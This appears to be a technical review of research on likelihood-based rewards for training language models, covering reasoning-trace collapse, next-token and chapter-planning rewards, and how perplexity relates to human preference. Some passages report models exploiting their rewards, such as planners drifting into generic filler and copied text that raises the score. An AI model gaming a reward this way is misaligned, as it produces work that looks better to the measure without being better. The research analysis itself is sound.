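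Larger models and other subjects give similar results. Tang and colleagues found that JEPO matched checker training on MATH test problems with an 8-billion-parameter model and did modestly better with a 70-billion-parameter model, reaching about 70%. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many fields, including law and economics. VeriFree raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with a second language model as the checker raised it to 65.9%. On the smaller models, the two methods were within half a point of each other.

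Yu and colleagues used RLPR to train Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics. It averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for training with a rule-based checker and 52.0% for a published model trained with a language-model checker. On Llama 3.1 8B, RLPR's advantage over the rule-based checker was larger, at 42.3% to 38.5%. Yu and colleagues' own run of VeriFree scored 49.4% on Qwen. The gap between RLPR and VeriFree may have more to do with training data, filtering and other details than with the reward, because Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the corresponding rewards differed by less than a point on MATH with greedy decoding.

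Yu and colleagues also tested whether their reward identifies correct answers. They collected several responses to each of 100 questions, half of them mathematical, and had people mark which responses were right. They then measured how often a reward ranked a correct response above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. On the general questions, a rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a specially trained language model scored 0.69. The likelihood reward beat the language model by at least 20%, even when it was computed by a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters. But the responses came from a model trained on other rewards, so the test doesn't establish whether the ranking would stay accurate under training that deliberately raises the likelihood.

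There is little direct evidence on whether models learn to exploit these rewards. Zhou and colleagues warn that models can exploit weaknesses in a learned checker, but neither they nor Yu and colleagues describe models exploiting their own rewards in their main experiments. The rise in benchmark accuracy suggests that any exploitation was mild, at least with short answers. Tang and colleagues report the closest thing to a warning sign. In one JEPO run on MATH, the share of correct answers on the training problems fell slightly late in training. They compare this to over-optimisation and attribute it to the difference between predicting the stored answer and satisfying the checker.

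*GeneralThinker* (May 2026) compares methods trained on the same 21,204 questions. Models trained with the log-probability reward and with a 0/1 reward both scored 31.5% on mathematics and science, but the log-probability reward led to higher scores on general knowledge tests, 36.4% versus 34.6%. The paper also tries to identify which parts of a reasoning trace deserve credit. It puts the correct answer in the prompt, recomputes the probability of each reasoning token, and compares it with the probability the original model gave that token without the answer. Tokens that become relatively more probable when the answer is known receive more credit.

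At first, this adjustment cut the general-knowledge average to 34.3%. After the method limited extreme values and prevented the adjustment from reversing the direction of an update, the averages rose to 34.0% on mathematics and science and 37.0% on general knowledge. More than half of the gain in mathematics and science comes from AMC23, where the score rose from 20% to 30%, a difference of four questions out of 40. The paper concedes that the extra credit may go to tokens that merely reveal the answer.

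### Reasoning disappears when the answers are long

The case for likelihood rewards depends mainly on tasks that a program can't check. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested two such datasets, each with about 50,000 training examples. Alpaca pairs everyday instructions with responses, and NuminaProof pairs theorems with proofs. This table compares the log-probability reward with SFT that uses no reasoning at all:

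| Model and dataset | Trace length in tokens, before → after | Perplexity before training | Perplexity after log-probability training | Perplexity after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 474 → 9 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 226 → 5 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 → 14 | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 → 17 | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

These lengths include five tokens of formatting, so the final traces are nearly empty. The identical perplexities are unsurprising because, once all the traces are practically the same, the reinforcement term has no differences to reward, and the rest of the training comes from the SFT term.

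Rewarding average token probability led to the same collapse. With plain probability as the reward, Llama kept its long traces on NuminaProof only because it learned almost nothing, and its perplexity stayed at 3.62. On the math problems with short answers, the log-probability reward also shortened the traces at first, but they later recovered.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues attributed the start of the collapse to a pattern in the untrained models. In a sample of 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems, longer traces for a given problem tended to make the reference answer less probable. Pooling all the NuminaProof traces hid this pattern and produced a slightly positive correlation, but training compares traces for the same question, so the correlation within each question is what matters. The models also predicted a proof better when it directly followed the theorem than when a trace came between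 them. An untrained model can therefore increase its reward most easily by writing shorter traces.

They tried three remedies:

- **A stronger KL penalty.** The traces stayed longer, but the reference answers became less probable than without the penalty.
- **A penalty for short traces**, with minimum lengths between 100 and 500 tokens. The result was the same.
- **A warm start**, in which they first trained the model to predict reference answers that followed its own traces, without training the traces themselves. This was meant to get the model used to having a trace in the context. The traces then settled at roughly 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched SFT.

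Preserving the reasoning therefore isn't enough to make it useful. One explanation the paper considers is that it is harder to tell which tokens deserve credit in a long trace, so short traces improve first and training eliminates the long ones before they become useful. But the paper notes that this doesn't explain why rewarding plain probability causes no dip in trace length on short answers, and that if it were right, the penalty for short traces should have helped.

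Another explanation is that a long answer lets the model reason internally while processing it, making a written trace unnecessary, whereas a six-token answer is too short for this. The paper suggests testing this on datasets with answers of intermediate length.

How the reward scores long answers may also contribute, though they don't test this. The scorer predicts each token of a proof after seeing all the correct tokens before it. Once the stored proof has introduced its main idea, the scorer can read the idea there, so a trace that found the same idea does little to improve its later predictions. A short numerical answer shows none of the work, so the scorer can get it only from the trace.

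### Longer training, and what it measures

Tang and colleagues got more hopeful results with JEPO. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on proofs from the same original collection, and JEPO achieved lower predictive loss on test proofs than SFT at both sizes. It was ahead after the same number of passes through the data and levelled off at a lower loss. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, however, JEPO's traces collapsed like those of the other methods, to 34 tokens on NuminaProof for Llama and 14 for Qwen.

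Kwiatkowski and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the amount of training. Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Their models were also larger, so it is hard to isolate the cause. Comparing the methods after an equal number of passes through the data also favours JEPO, because it uses extra compute to generate several traces for every proof, while SFT generates none.

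Much of this result also depended on the SFT term. When Tang and colleagues removed it, leaving an update similar to one other researchers have used on unlabelled books, the loss levelled off at a worse value. The reasoning seems to have helped, since JEPO beat SFT alone, but it wasn't enough without direct training on the proofs.

A more serious limitation is that both groups evaluated long answers with likelihood, the same quantity they trained on. Tang and colleagues say they didn't evaluate proofs written by the models because long answers were hard to assess even with frontier models. A model with lower loss is better at predicting the next token of somebody else's proof when all the previous tokens are correct. When it writes its own proof, it has to continue from its own mistakes, and one false step can make the whole proof invalid. For Alpaca, we likewise can't tell from the matching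 perplexities whether people would find the responses more helpful. The DeepScaleR results are a good reason not to assume they would, because accuracy improved there while perplexity got worse.

Tang and colleagues report one experiment that comes closer to measuring quality. They trained 70-billion-parameter models on about 22,000 mathematics questions, at least 40% of which had answers their checking program couldn't handle, such as an inequality with conditions attached. In evaluation, an answer counted as correct if either the program or a majority of five votes from a language model accepted it. By this measure, JEPO improved faster than training with the program alone and finished slightly ahead, especially on the questions the program couldn't check. But these answers were still single expressions. For longer text, the best evidence so far is the win rates that Xu, Chakraborty and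 colleagues reported on paragraph revision and medical questions.

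## Can ordinary text serve as the reward, without questions and answers?

The training runs described so far mostly relied on prompts that came with reference answers, but any document can provide the same kind of exercise. A program cuts the text in two, shows the policy the first part and hides the rest. The policy writes a thought or a plan, and it earns a reward if the hidden continuation then becomes more likely. A single book has thousands of places to cut, and nobody has to label them.

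Researchers have mainly tried using ordinary text as the reward at two scales, the next token and the next chapter of a novel. Rewarding a model for thoughts that help predict the next token has improved its scores on mathematics and science tests. Rewarding it for plans that help predict the next chapter has produced chapters that people tended to prefer, but that evidence comes from a few dozen comparisons.

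### Thinking before the next token

Quiet-STaR (Zelikman et al., 2024) was an early method of this kind. The model writes a short thought after each token of ordinary web text, and training reinforces the thoughts that make the following tokens more probable. Later methods write longer thoughts at fewer positions.

Reinforcement Pre-Training, or RPT, from Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), replaces the likelihood with a simple match. The policy reads the text up to a point, reasons about what comes next and then makes a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. The policy makes eight attempts at each position.

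A match reward gives no credit for near misses and, like the raw-probability score discussed earlier, favours always guessing the most likely option. Most tokens are also too easy to teach the policy anything, since all eight attempts will succeed. Dong and colleagues therefore used a small model to find the positions where the next token was hard to predict, and trained only on those.

They present RPT as a way to learn from web text, but their experiments used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. The starting model had 14 billion parameters and had already learned to reason. This table gives the percentage of next tokens it predicted correctly in held-out problems, at positions above three levels of uncertainty (measured by entropy):

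| Model | Above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, predicting directly | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Original, reasoning first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Reasoning made the original model's predictions nearly useless, presumably because it had learned to solve problems rather than to guess the next word of someone else's solution. RPT beat direct prediction, which is the fairer comparison, by three to four percentage points.

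The training also helped with ordinary questions. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines. On a separate set of 200 questions with checkable answers, RPT raised the score from 51.2% to 56.3%, while ordinary next-token training on the same mathematics text lowered it to 10.7%.

In one of the published thoughts, the policy had to continue the words "we can go over some" in a text about calculating a vector's magnitude, and it considered "examples", "steps" and "methods". It was reasoning about how textbooks are worded, not about vectors. Any of the three would serve a reader equally well, but only one would earn the reward.

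### What the no-thought baseline does

RLP, the method of Hatamizadeh and colleagues, rewards a thought by how much it raises the log-likelihood of the true next token, rather than by whether the prediction matches that token. If a thought raises the token's probability from 0.01 to 0.2, RLP gives it a reward of ln 20, or 3.0 nats, whereas RPT would give it nothing in most attempts. The probability without a thought comes from the slowly updated copy of the policy. After every training step, the copy's weights become 99.9% of their old value plus 0.1% of the policy's current weights. RLP's update to the policy changes only how it writes its thoughts, so the update has no SFT term.

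Subtracting the copy's prediction has little influence on training, because RLP compares each thought with the average for the same position and the prediction cancels. The same happens whenever training compares outputs for the same context. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the copy's slow updates help to prevent reward hacking, but it is hard to see how they could if the prediction has no effect on the model's updates. The cancellation also means that RLP can reinforce a thought that made the next token less likely than it would have been without one, as long as the other thoughts were worse.

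### Gains from RLP

The table shows average scores on mathematics and science tests for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. The last column gives the scores after all three versions received the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Training | Average score (%) | After further training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Continued ordinary pretraining | 30.9 | 39.9 |
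| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

A 12-billion-parameter model improved much more, from 42.8% to 61.3%, and after further training it scored 68.1%, compared with 65.3% without RLP. The lead over the original model shrank with later training, from 5.7 to 3.2 points for the small model and from 18.5 to 2.8 for the large one, although the paper describes the gains as compounding. Ordinary later training probably also teaches much of what RLP teaches, such as the habit of reasoning before answering.

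RLP uses a lot of extra computation to write the thoughts, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared methods with equal computation. RLP on 170 million tokens averaged 43.4%, while ordinary pretraining on 6 billion tokens from the same collection averaged 38.0%. They also ran RPT themselves on the small model, where it scored 35.7% to RLP's 42.9% with equal computation, and 41.7% to 43.4% with equal amounts of text. The thoughts need to be long. RLP averaged 42.2% when they were limited to 2,048 tokens, but 11.5%, far below the original model, when they were limited to 64.

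The results that bear most directly on ordinary text come from a comparison of training collections. Starting from a model that scored 34.2%, RLP reached 41.7% with academic papers and 41.6% with mathematics textbooks. Three collections prepared for teaching models to reason gave between 41.4% and 43.4%, so the ordinary documents were almost as good. (The paper also lists a web collection, which scored 42.1%, but it consisted of question-and-answer pairs.)

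Both methods hide only one token, so the scorer can't read ahead. This avoids a problem with long reference answers, where the scorer could get the main idea from the answer itself and the reasoning became unnecessary. But a single token is a very narrow target. All of these tests also have answers that a program can check, so they don't show whether the same reward would improve writing.

### Rewarding a plan for the next chapter

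The main test on writing is *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025), which uses a method called Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement (VR-CLI). The policy, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, reads information about a novel, reasons about it and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the same model is the scorer, and at test time it also writes the chapter from the plan.

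The policy receives an outline of the whole book, a summary of the chapters so far, descriptions of three main characters, the full text of the previous chapter, and a synopsis of the chapter it is planning, so it doesn't have to invent the story. The synopsis averages about 150 tokens, or 7% of the chapter's length. The frozen model receives the same information, so a plan can only help by working out details or making that information easier to use.

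Let x be the story information, a the plan and y the real next chapter. The improvement is the percentage by which the plan lowers the chapter's perplexity (PPL):

I = 100 × [1 − PPL(y | x, a) / PPL(y | x)]

If the perplexity falls from 20 to 19.6, for example, I is 2. The reward depends on which range the improvement falls in:

| Fall in perplexity | Reward |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to 1% | 0.5 |
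| 1% to 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

These small percentages add up because they apply to every token of a long text. A 2% fall in perplexity is a gain of 0.02 nats per token, or about 50 nats over an average training chapter of 2,450 tokens. A detail that gained 2.77 nats, as the corrected drug dose did in the earlier example, would lower the perplexity of a chapter this long by only 0.11%. A plan therefore needs many such details, or a small effect on a large share of the words, to reach the upper ranges.

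A plan earns half of the full reward for the first small improvement. Gurung and Lapata chose this because good plans were rare at the start, when the average plan made the chapter slightly harder to predict (−0.06%). A harmful plan falls below the lowest threshold and gets 0, as an empty plan would, so the policy gains nothing by replacing a harmful plan with an empty one. This may be why the reasoning stayed about the same length (780 words before training and 800 after), while the traces in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments on long answers almost vanished. The frozen scorer may also have helped, because it leaves no SFT term to take over the learning.

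The data came from 30 novels, nearly all from 2024, chosen partly for popularity and critical acclaim. The recent dates made it less likely that the models had already been trained on the books. Twenty-two novels provided 1,004 training chapters, four provided 162 chapters for choosing the best version of the model, and the other four provided 181 test chapters.

### What readers preferred

Gurung and Lapata compared the trained planner with three alternatives: the same planner without training, the frozen model writing with no plan, and a model fine-tuned directly on the chapters (SFT). They took five chapters from each of the four test novels, which gave 20 comparisons for each pair of methods. The judges were native English speakers who worked in creative writing. Each comparison had one judge, who read the story information and two versions of the next chapter.

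The table shows how often judges preferred the trained planner's chapter, preferred the alternative, or had no preference. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Criterion | Against untrained planner | Against no plan | Against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 10–6–4 | 9–8–3 | 17–2–1 |
| Characters | 8–5–7 | 7–8–5 | 17–2–1 |
| Creativity | 12–5–3 | 13–3–4 | 16–3–1 |
| Development | 10–5–5 | 9–8–3 | 17–2–1 |
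| Language | 10–7–3 | 12–3–5 | 16–2–2 |
| Overall | 11–6–3 | 13–4–3 | 18–2–0 |

The trained planner won overall against all three alternatives. Its largest margin was over the SFT model, but that result is the least informative because the SFT model had overfitted to the small set of novels and often repeated itself. Only the comparison with the untrained planner isolates the effect of the reward, and the trained planner won it 11 to 6. If judges had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The trained planner's 13 to 4 win over no plan is less likely to be luck, but part of that advantage comes from having any plan at all, since the untrained planner also beat no plan, 12 to 6.

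Planning seems to have improved the chapters' creativity and language more than their story. Chapters written with the trained planner were about even with those written without a plan on plot, characters and development. This is a little surprising because the plans mostly describe events and characters, although both versions already had the synopsis to follow.

According to the abstract, the effect was stronger in science fiction and fantasy. The next table compares the average fall in perplexity with the judges' overall preferences. Some novels count towards two genres.

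| Genre | Fall in perplexity, untrained → trained | Against untrained planner | Against no plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68% → 1.68% | 3–1–1 | 5–0–0 |
| Fantasy | 0.50% → 1.11% | 6–4–0 | 4–4–2 |
| Romance | 0.27% → 0.91% | 3–2–0 | 2–2–1 |
| Historical | −0.33% → 0.60% | 5–3–2 | 6–2–2 |

The science fiction result is based on five chapters of one novel. For fantasy, the trained planner only tied with using no plan, so the judges' choices don't support the claim. There are too few comparisons to draw firm conclusions about genre.

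A smaller model with 3 billion parameters benefited less. Even after training, its plans changed the average perplexity by less than 0.2% in every genre, and slightly worsened it in three of the four. Judges split 9 to 8 between its chapters and those written without a plan. It did better overall than its untrained version, by 10 to 6, but lost on creativity, by 8 to 5.

### Does more likely mean better?

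VR-CLI assumes that if a plan makes the real chapter more likely, the model will write a better chapter from it. Gurung and Lapata state this assumption, and they tested it by checking whether larger improvements in perplexity went with stronger preferences. Across 60 comparisons between the 7-billion-parameter versions, the rank correlation was 0.33 (p = 0.01), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

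This is modest support. The 60 comparisons used the same 20 chapters three times, so they provide less independent evidence than the p-value implies. But the judgements were also noisy, which tends to make a correlation look weaker. When three judges rated the same 20 pairs, their agreement was only 0.21 for overall quality and 0.06 for language, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The true correlation could therefore be higher than 0.33.

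The assumption also depends on the quality of the text. In early tests, judges almost always preferred the real chapter to anything the models wrote, so moving towards the real chapter was a sensible goal. But those chapters came from successful novels by professional authors, and a random web page may not be better than what a model writes.

The judges also did not see the plans. They read chapters written by the frozen model, which could ignore a poor plan and follow the synopsis. Some of the plans were poor. In one example from *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*, a novel in the test set, the untrained planner's plan went through the chapter's events in order and lowered the perplexity by 1.50%. The trained planner's plan lowered it by 2.58%, enough for the full reward, but would be less useful to someone writing the chapter. It confused the chapter with the end of the book and finished by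 repeating that the chapter ends "with a sense of closure". Both plans also contained placeholder text copied from the instructions.

The training also encouraged copying. Before training, 61% of the three-word sequences in the planner's reasoning didn't appear in the story information, compared with 30% after training. The scorer already had the original passages, so the copies added no facts, but repeating relevant details closer to the chapter may have made them easier to use. Gurung and Lapata suggest that more data and a stronger KL penalty might reduce the repetition. They set the penalty's coefficient to one millionth because a weak penalty had given better results in early tests.

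### Subtracting the gain on an unrelated chapter

A follow-up paper addressed the repetition by changing the reward. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, observed that planners trained with VR-CLI drifted towards generic writing advice, such as saying that the chapter is interesting. Such advice slightly improves the prediction of almost any chapter. They therefore measured how much each plan also helped to predict a random chapter from a different book, and subtracted part of that gain:

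R = I(real next chapter) − γ × I(random chapter from another book)

They set γ to 0.5. Training uses the same random chapter for all the plans it compares, so the choice of chapter doesn't put any plan at a disadvantage.

Suppose a vague plan lowers the perplexity of both chapters by 2%, and a specific plan lowers that of the real chapter by 1.6% and has no effect on the other. The original improvement ranks the vague plan higher, 2 against 1.6. With the subtraction at γ = 0.5, the vague plan falls to 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the specific plan stays at 1.6. The vague plan still keeps half of its value and would beat a specific plan worth 0.8. Only γ = 1 would remove the whole benefit. The formula also gives a bonus to a plan that makes the other book harder to predict, which doesn't help with writing this one.

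The new reward made the plans much more varied. The number of distinct words divided by the total number of words rose from 0.046 to 0.136 in the final plans, and from 0.072 to 0.087 in the reasoning. In the published example, a character called Louise is in a holding cell. The plan from the model trained with the original reward mentions her situation but soon keeps repeating that the chapter is important and that the reader will be eager to know what happens next. In the plan from the model trained with the new reward, an officer tells Louise that she has been accused, she replies sarcastically, and she worries about her brother.

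Variety doesn't guarantee quality, and Gurung and colleagues did not ask people to compare chapters from the two rewards. They did ask judges to compare five models, 20 times for each pair. The model trained to write out its reasoning came first. LiteReason, their method for replacing part of that reasoning with vectors that the model processes directly, came second, well ahead of the other three. This order largely matched the models' scores on the new reward. The first model scored 0.67, LiteReason 0.48, and the rest at most 0.12. The new reward can therefore distinguish clearly better planners from weaker ones, but we don't know whether it does so more reliably than the original.

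Testing a plan on a random chapter from another novel also wouldn't reveal that the plan is specific to the book but vague about the chapter. For example, a list of the main characters and a description of the setting could improve the prediction of every chapter in the same novel. Gurung and colleagues suggest subtracting the gain on other chapters of the same book, but they warn that this might discourage the planner from mentioning true facts about characters who appear throughout.

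## How does predictive loss compare with human preference?

Gurung and Lapata found only a modest correlation (0.33) between how well a plan predicted the real chapter and how much judges liked the chapter written from it. Earlier research on chatbots and summaries helps explain why. Models that predict human text better usually write better responses, but likelihood poorly predicts which of two responses from the same model people will prefer. Human preferences are also flawed, and comparing responses with expert text could expose some errors that raters miss.

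### One stored text or two responses

A likelihood reward compares an output with one existing text, while a preference compares two outputs for the same request. Suppose a patient asks what dose of a drug to take, and the policy writes two answers. A likelihood reward scores each answer against a doctor's stored reply, and nobody has to read the answers. To give a preference, a person reads both answers and picks the better one, without needing a stored reply.

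To train a reward model on such choices, researchers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their reward model to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the response people chose. If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4, the difference of 0.8 gives a predicted 69% chance that a person will choose A. The loss is then 0.37 nats if the person chooses A and 1.17 if they choose B.

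A reward model also learns from a predictive loss, but it predicts a judgement of a response instead of the words of a text. The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. It assumes that one number can describe how good a response is. If half of users want a short answer and half want a long one, both answers get the same score unless the request shows which one the user wants.

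### Better predictors made better chatbots

The strongest evidence that predictive loss and human judgement agree comes from Meena, a chatbot that Google researchers trained on social media conversations. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) built many versions, varying the number of layers, the length of training and other settings. They measured each version's perplexity on test conversations and asked crowd workers whether its replies made sense and whether they were specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense after "I love tennis", but it isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks.

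On a fixed set of 1,477 conversations, differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation between versions in sensibleness and 94% in specificity. The relationship was about as strong when workers chatted freely with the bots. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, averaged 72% on the two measures, compared with 86% for people. The paper suggested that lowering perplexity further might close the gap.

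This result depended on what the workers were asked to judge. Adiwardana and colleagues also tested a trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for the chatbot DialoGPT. The trivial bot's weakness showed only when workers judged specificity, on which it scored zero.

Every version in this comparison also sampled 20 candidate replies and kept the most probable. Tuning this procedure and adding a filter raised Meena's score from 72% to 79%. Test perplexity can't account for this gain because it depends on the model's probabilities, not on how they are used to pick a reply.

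### Lower perplexity, less popular answers

A few months later, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reported an exception to the pattern. It introduced BlenderBot, a family of chatbots from Facebook. The 9.4-billion-parameter version had lower perplexity than the 2.7-billion-parameter version (8.59 against 8.98, averaged over four dialogue datasets), but people found the smaller version more engaging in 56% of direct comparisons. The smaller version also beat Meena by a wider margin (75% to 25%) than the larger version did (67% to 33%). The two versions did about equally well when people judged which bot sounded more human. The paper doesn't explain the result, and 56% is a narrow margin, so this is weak evidence that better prediction made the chatbot worse.

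The same paper has stronger evidence that perplexity misses something people care about. When the 2.7-billion-parameter model had to write at least 20 tokens per reply, people found it more engaging than the unconstrained version in 83% of comparisons. The requirement also raised its win rate against Meena from 50% to 75%. It didn't change the model's weights, so the test perplexity stayed the same.

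Stiennon and colleagues compared training on likelihood with training on preferences. Their models summarized Reddit posts, and labelers compared these summaries with the ones the original posters had written. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback in 61% of comparisons. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained by supervised fine-tuning to predict the posters' summaries, in 43%.

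"Learning to summarize from human feedback" points out that maximising likelihood doesn't distinguish invented facts from harmless synonyms, and that it also teaches the model to imitate the poor summaries in the training data along with the good ones.

The models trained with feedback wrote longer summaries, and at 6.7 billion parameters the extra length explained about a third of their advantage over SFT. Collecting the feedback also took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and the researchers could not afford to test whether spending the same effort on high-quality demonstrations would have improved SFT as much.

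InstructGPT extended this approach from summaries to general instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They call the language modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

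GPT-3 had no training in following instructions, so the comparison favours InstructGPT. A fairer comparison is with the SFT model, which was fine-tuned on answers written by labelers. InstructGPT beat it 73% of the time, while GPT-3 models fine-tuned on two large collections of standard language tasks beat the same SFT model 27% and 30% of the time. All three losing models had learned to predict target texts that seemed suitable, but the labelers' demonstrations were much closer to what users asked for, so the choice of training text matters a lot.

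Predicting web text well also means predicting its common mistakes, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. TruthfulQA uses questions that invite such mistakes to test whether models repeat them. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT, which was trained with human feedback, gave truthful and informative answers on this test about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarisation, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT still sometimes invented facts or accepted false premises in questions.

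Askell and colleagues compared imitation learning with preference modeling on the same pairs of good and bad responses. The imitation model learned to predict the good response in each pair, while the preference model learned to score the good response above the bad one. The imitation model then ranked new responses by their average log-probability per token.

The preference model was considerably more accurate than imitation when quality was a matter of degree, as with a summary or how pleasant a situation would be. When a response was either right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests, the two did about equally well. The paper's explanation is that imitation either uses only the best examples, which limits the data, or copies many mediocre ones. A preference model can learn from two mediocre responses because its training only requires a judgment of which is better.

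Two of the right-or-wrong tasks, writing code and completing a passage, closely resembled the models' pretraining, which probably helped imitation. The result still fits the pattern with likelihood rewards, where the best evidence comes from questions with one short correct answer.

### Why the correlation can disappear within one model

Meena's results are consistent with these. A larger or better-trained model tends to predict text more accurately and write more sensible replies, so prediction and reply quality improve together across models. That correlation is little help in judging which of two replies from one model is better, and test perplexity can't rank them because it is a single number for the whole model.

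A score for individual replies can also correlate with quality across models but not within them. Suppose three models each write two replies to the same request:

| Model | Likelihood score, reply 1 | Human rating, reply 1 | Likelihood score, reply 2 | Human rating, reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Strong | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

The models' average likelihood scores and average ratings rise together perfectly, and the correlation over all six replies is 0.92. But within every model, the reply with the higher likelihood score has the lower rating. Reinforcement learning compares outputs from one policy for the same prompt, so training on this score would reinforce the lower-rated reply every time.

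Stiennon and colleagues had labelers choose between two summaries of the same text by the same model, then checked how often the chosen summary also scored higher on various measures. In this table, guessing would score 50%. The log-probabilities come from a 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model, and the reward model is the same size.

| Writer of both summaries | Higher log-probability (%) | Longer summary (%) | Reward model (%) | Another labeler (%) |
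|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B SFT model, Reddit | 61.9 | 54.4 | 70.8 | 68.6 |
| 6.7B SFT model, Reddit | 54.3 | 56.9 | 69.7 | 70.8 |
| 6.7B human-feedback model, Reddit | 47.3 | 55.8 | 62.3 | 60.4 |
| 6.7B SFT model, news | 47.6 | 62.4 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

Log-probability was somewhat useful for predicting labelers' preferences among summaries from the weakest model, but it was no better than guessing for summaries from the strongest. Perhaps it can identify badly garbled summaries, which better models rarely produce. The reward model agreed with labelers about as often as labelers agreed with each other.

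Length explains part of the difference. The shorter summary had the higher log-probability in 64% to 74% of comparisons, while labelers tended to prefer the longer one. Averaging log-probability over tokens should reduce this bias, but when Askell and colleagues did so on a similar dataset, preference modelling still performed far better.

These log-probabilities score the summary itself, while the main reward discussed here scores a held-out text that follows it, so they don't test that reward directly. The study's closest measure to that reward is ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE matched labelers' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from the SFT models but only 50% on those from the human-feedback model. A likelihood reward is more flexible than counting shared words, but it also depends on one reference. The drop in agreement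 is a reason to check, for each new policy, whether the reward still matches human preferences on that policy's outputs.

### When log-probabilities become the reward model

Another way to use log-probabilities is to train them on preferences. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model that learn from the same preference pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. An explicit reward model converts the language model's internal representation of a response into a score. An implicit reward model has no separate score and uses

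r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where x is the request, y is the response, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. The reward is high if training has made the response more probable.

Any difference in accuracy must then come from how the models compute the reward. Razin and colleagues argue that implicit models depend too much on exact wording, and they show why with one-token responses. Suppose people prefer "Yes" to "No". A language model gives each possible token a raw score and then normalises these scores into probabilities. The normalising term is the same for both tokens, so

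log π(Yes) − log π(No) = score(Yes) − score(No)

If the internal representations are fixed, training changes only the parameters for "Yes" and "No", so the model learns nothing about whether "Sure" is better than "Nope". An explicit reward model can learn this. The representation of "Sure" is probably similar to that of "Yes", so raising the reward for "Yes" also raises it for "Sure".

In longer responses, the preferred and rejected tokens follow different words, so the normalising terms no longer cancel. Making one word more probable can then make a synonym less probable, because the probabilities of all the possible words at that position must sum to one. Training can therefore reduce the reward for a good response that is worded differently.

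To test this, the researchers asked models whether they agreed with various statements. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models were only 2% accurate. Failing to learn the meaning would not by itself explain this, since guessing would give 50%.

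They then trained reward models on larger datasets, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
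| Mathematics | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit models did worse when the wording changed but better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, so the title's description of language models as poor reward models is a little too broad. The paper does not establish why the results differed.

The paper also tests whether implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The researchers trained both kinds of model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit models. They couldn't generate a single correct route, so a model can evidently recognise a good response without being able to write one.

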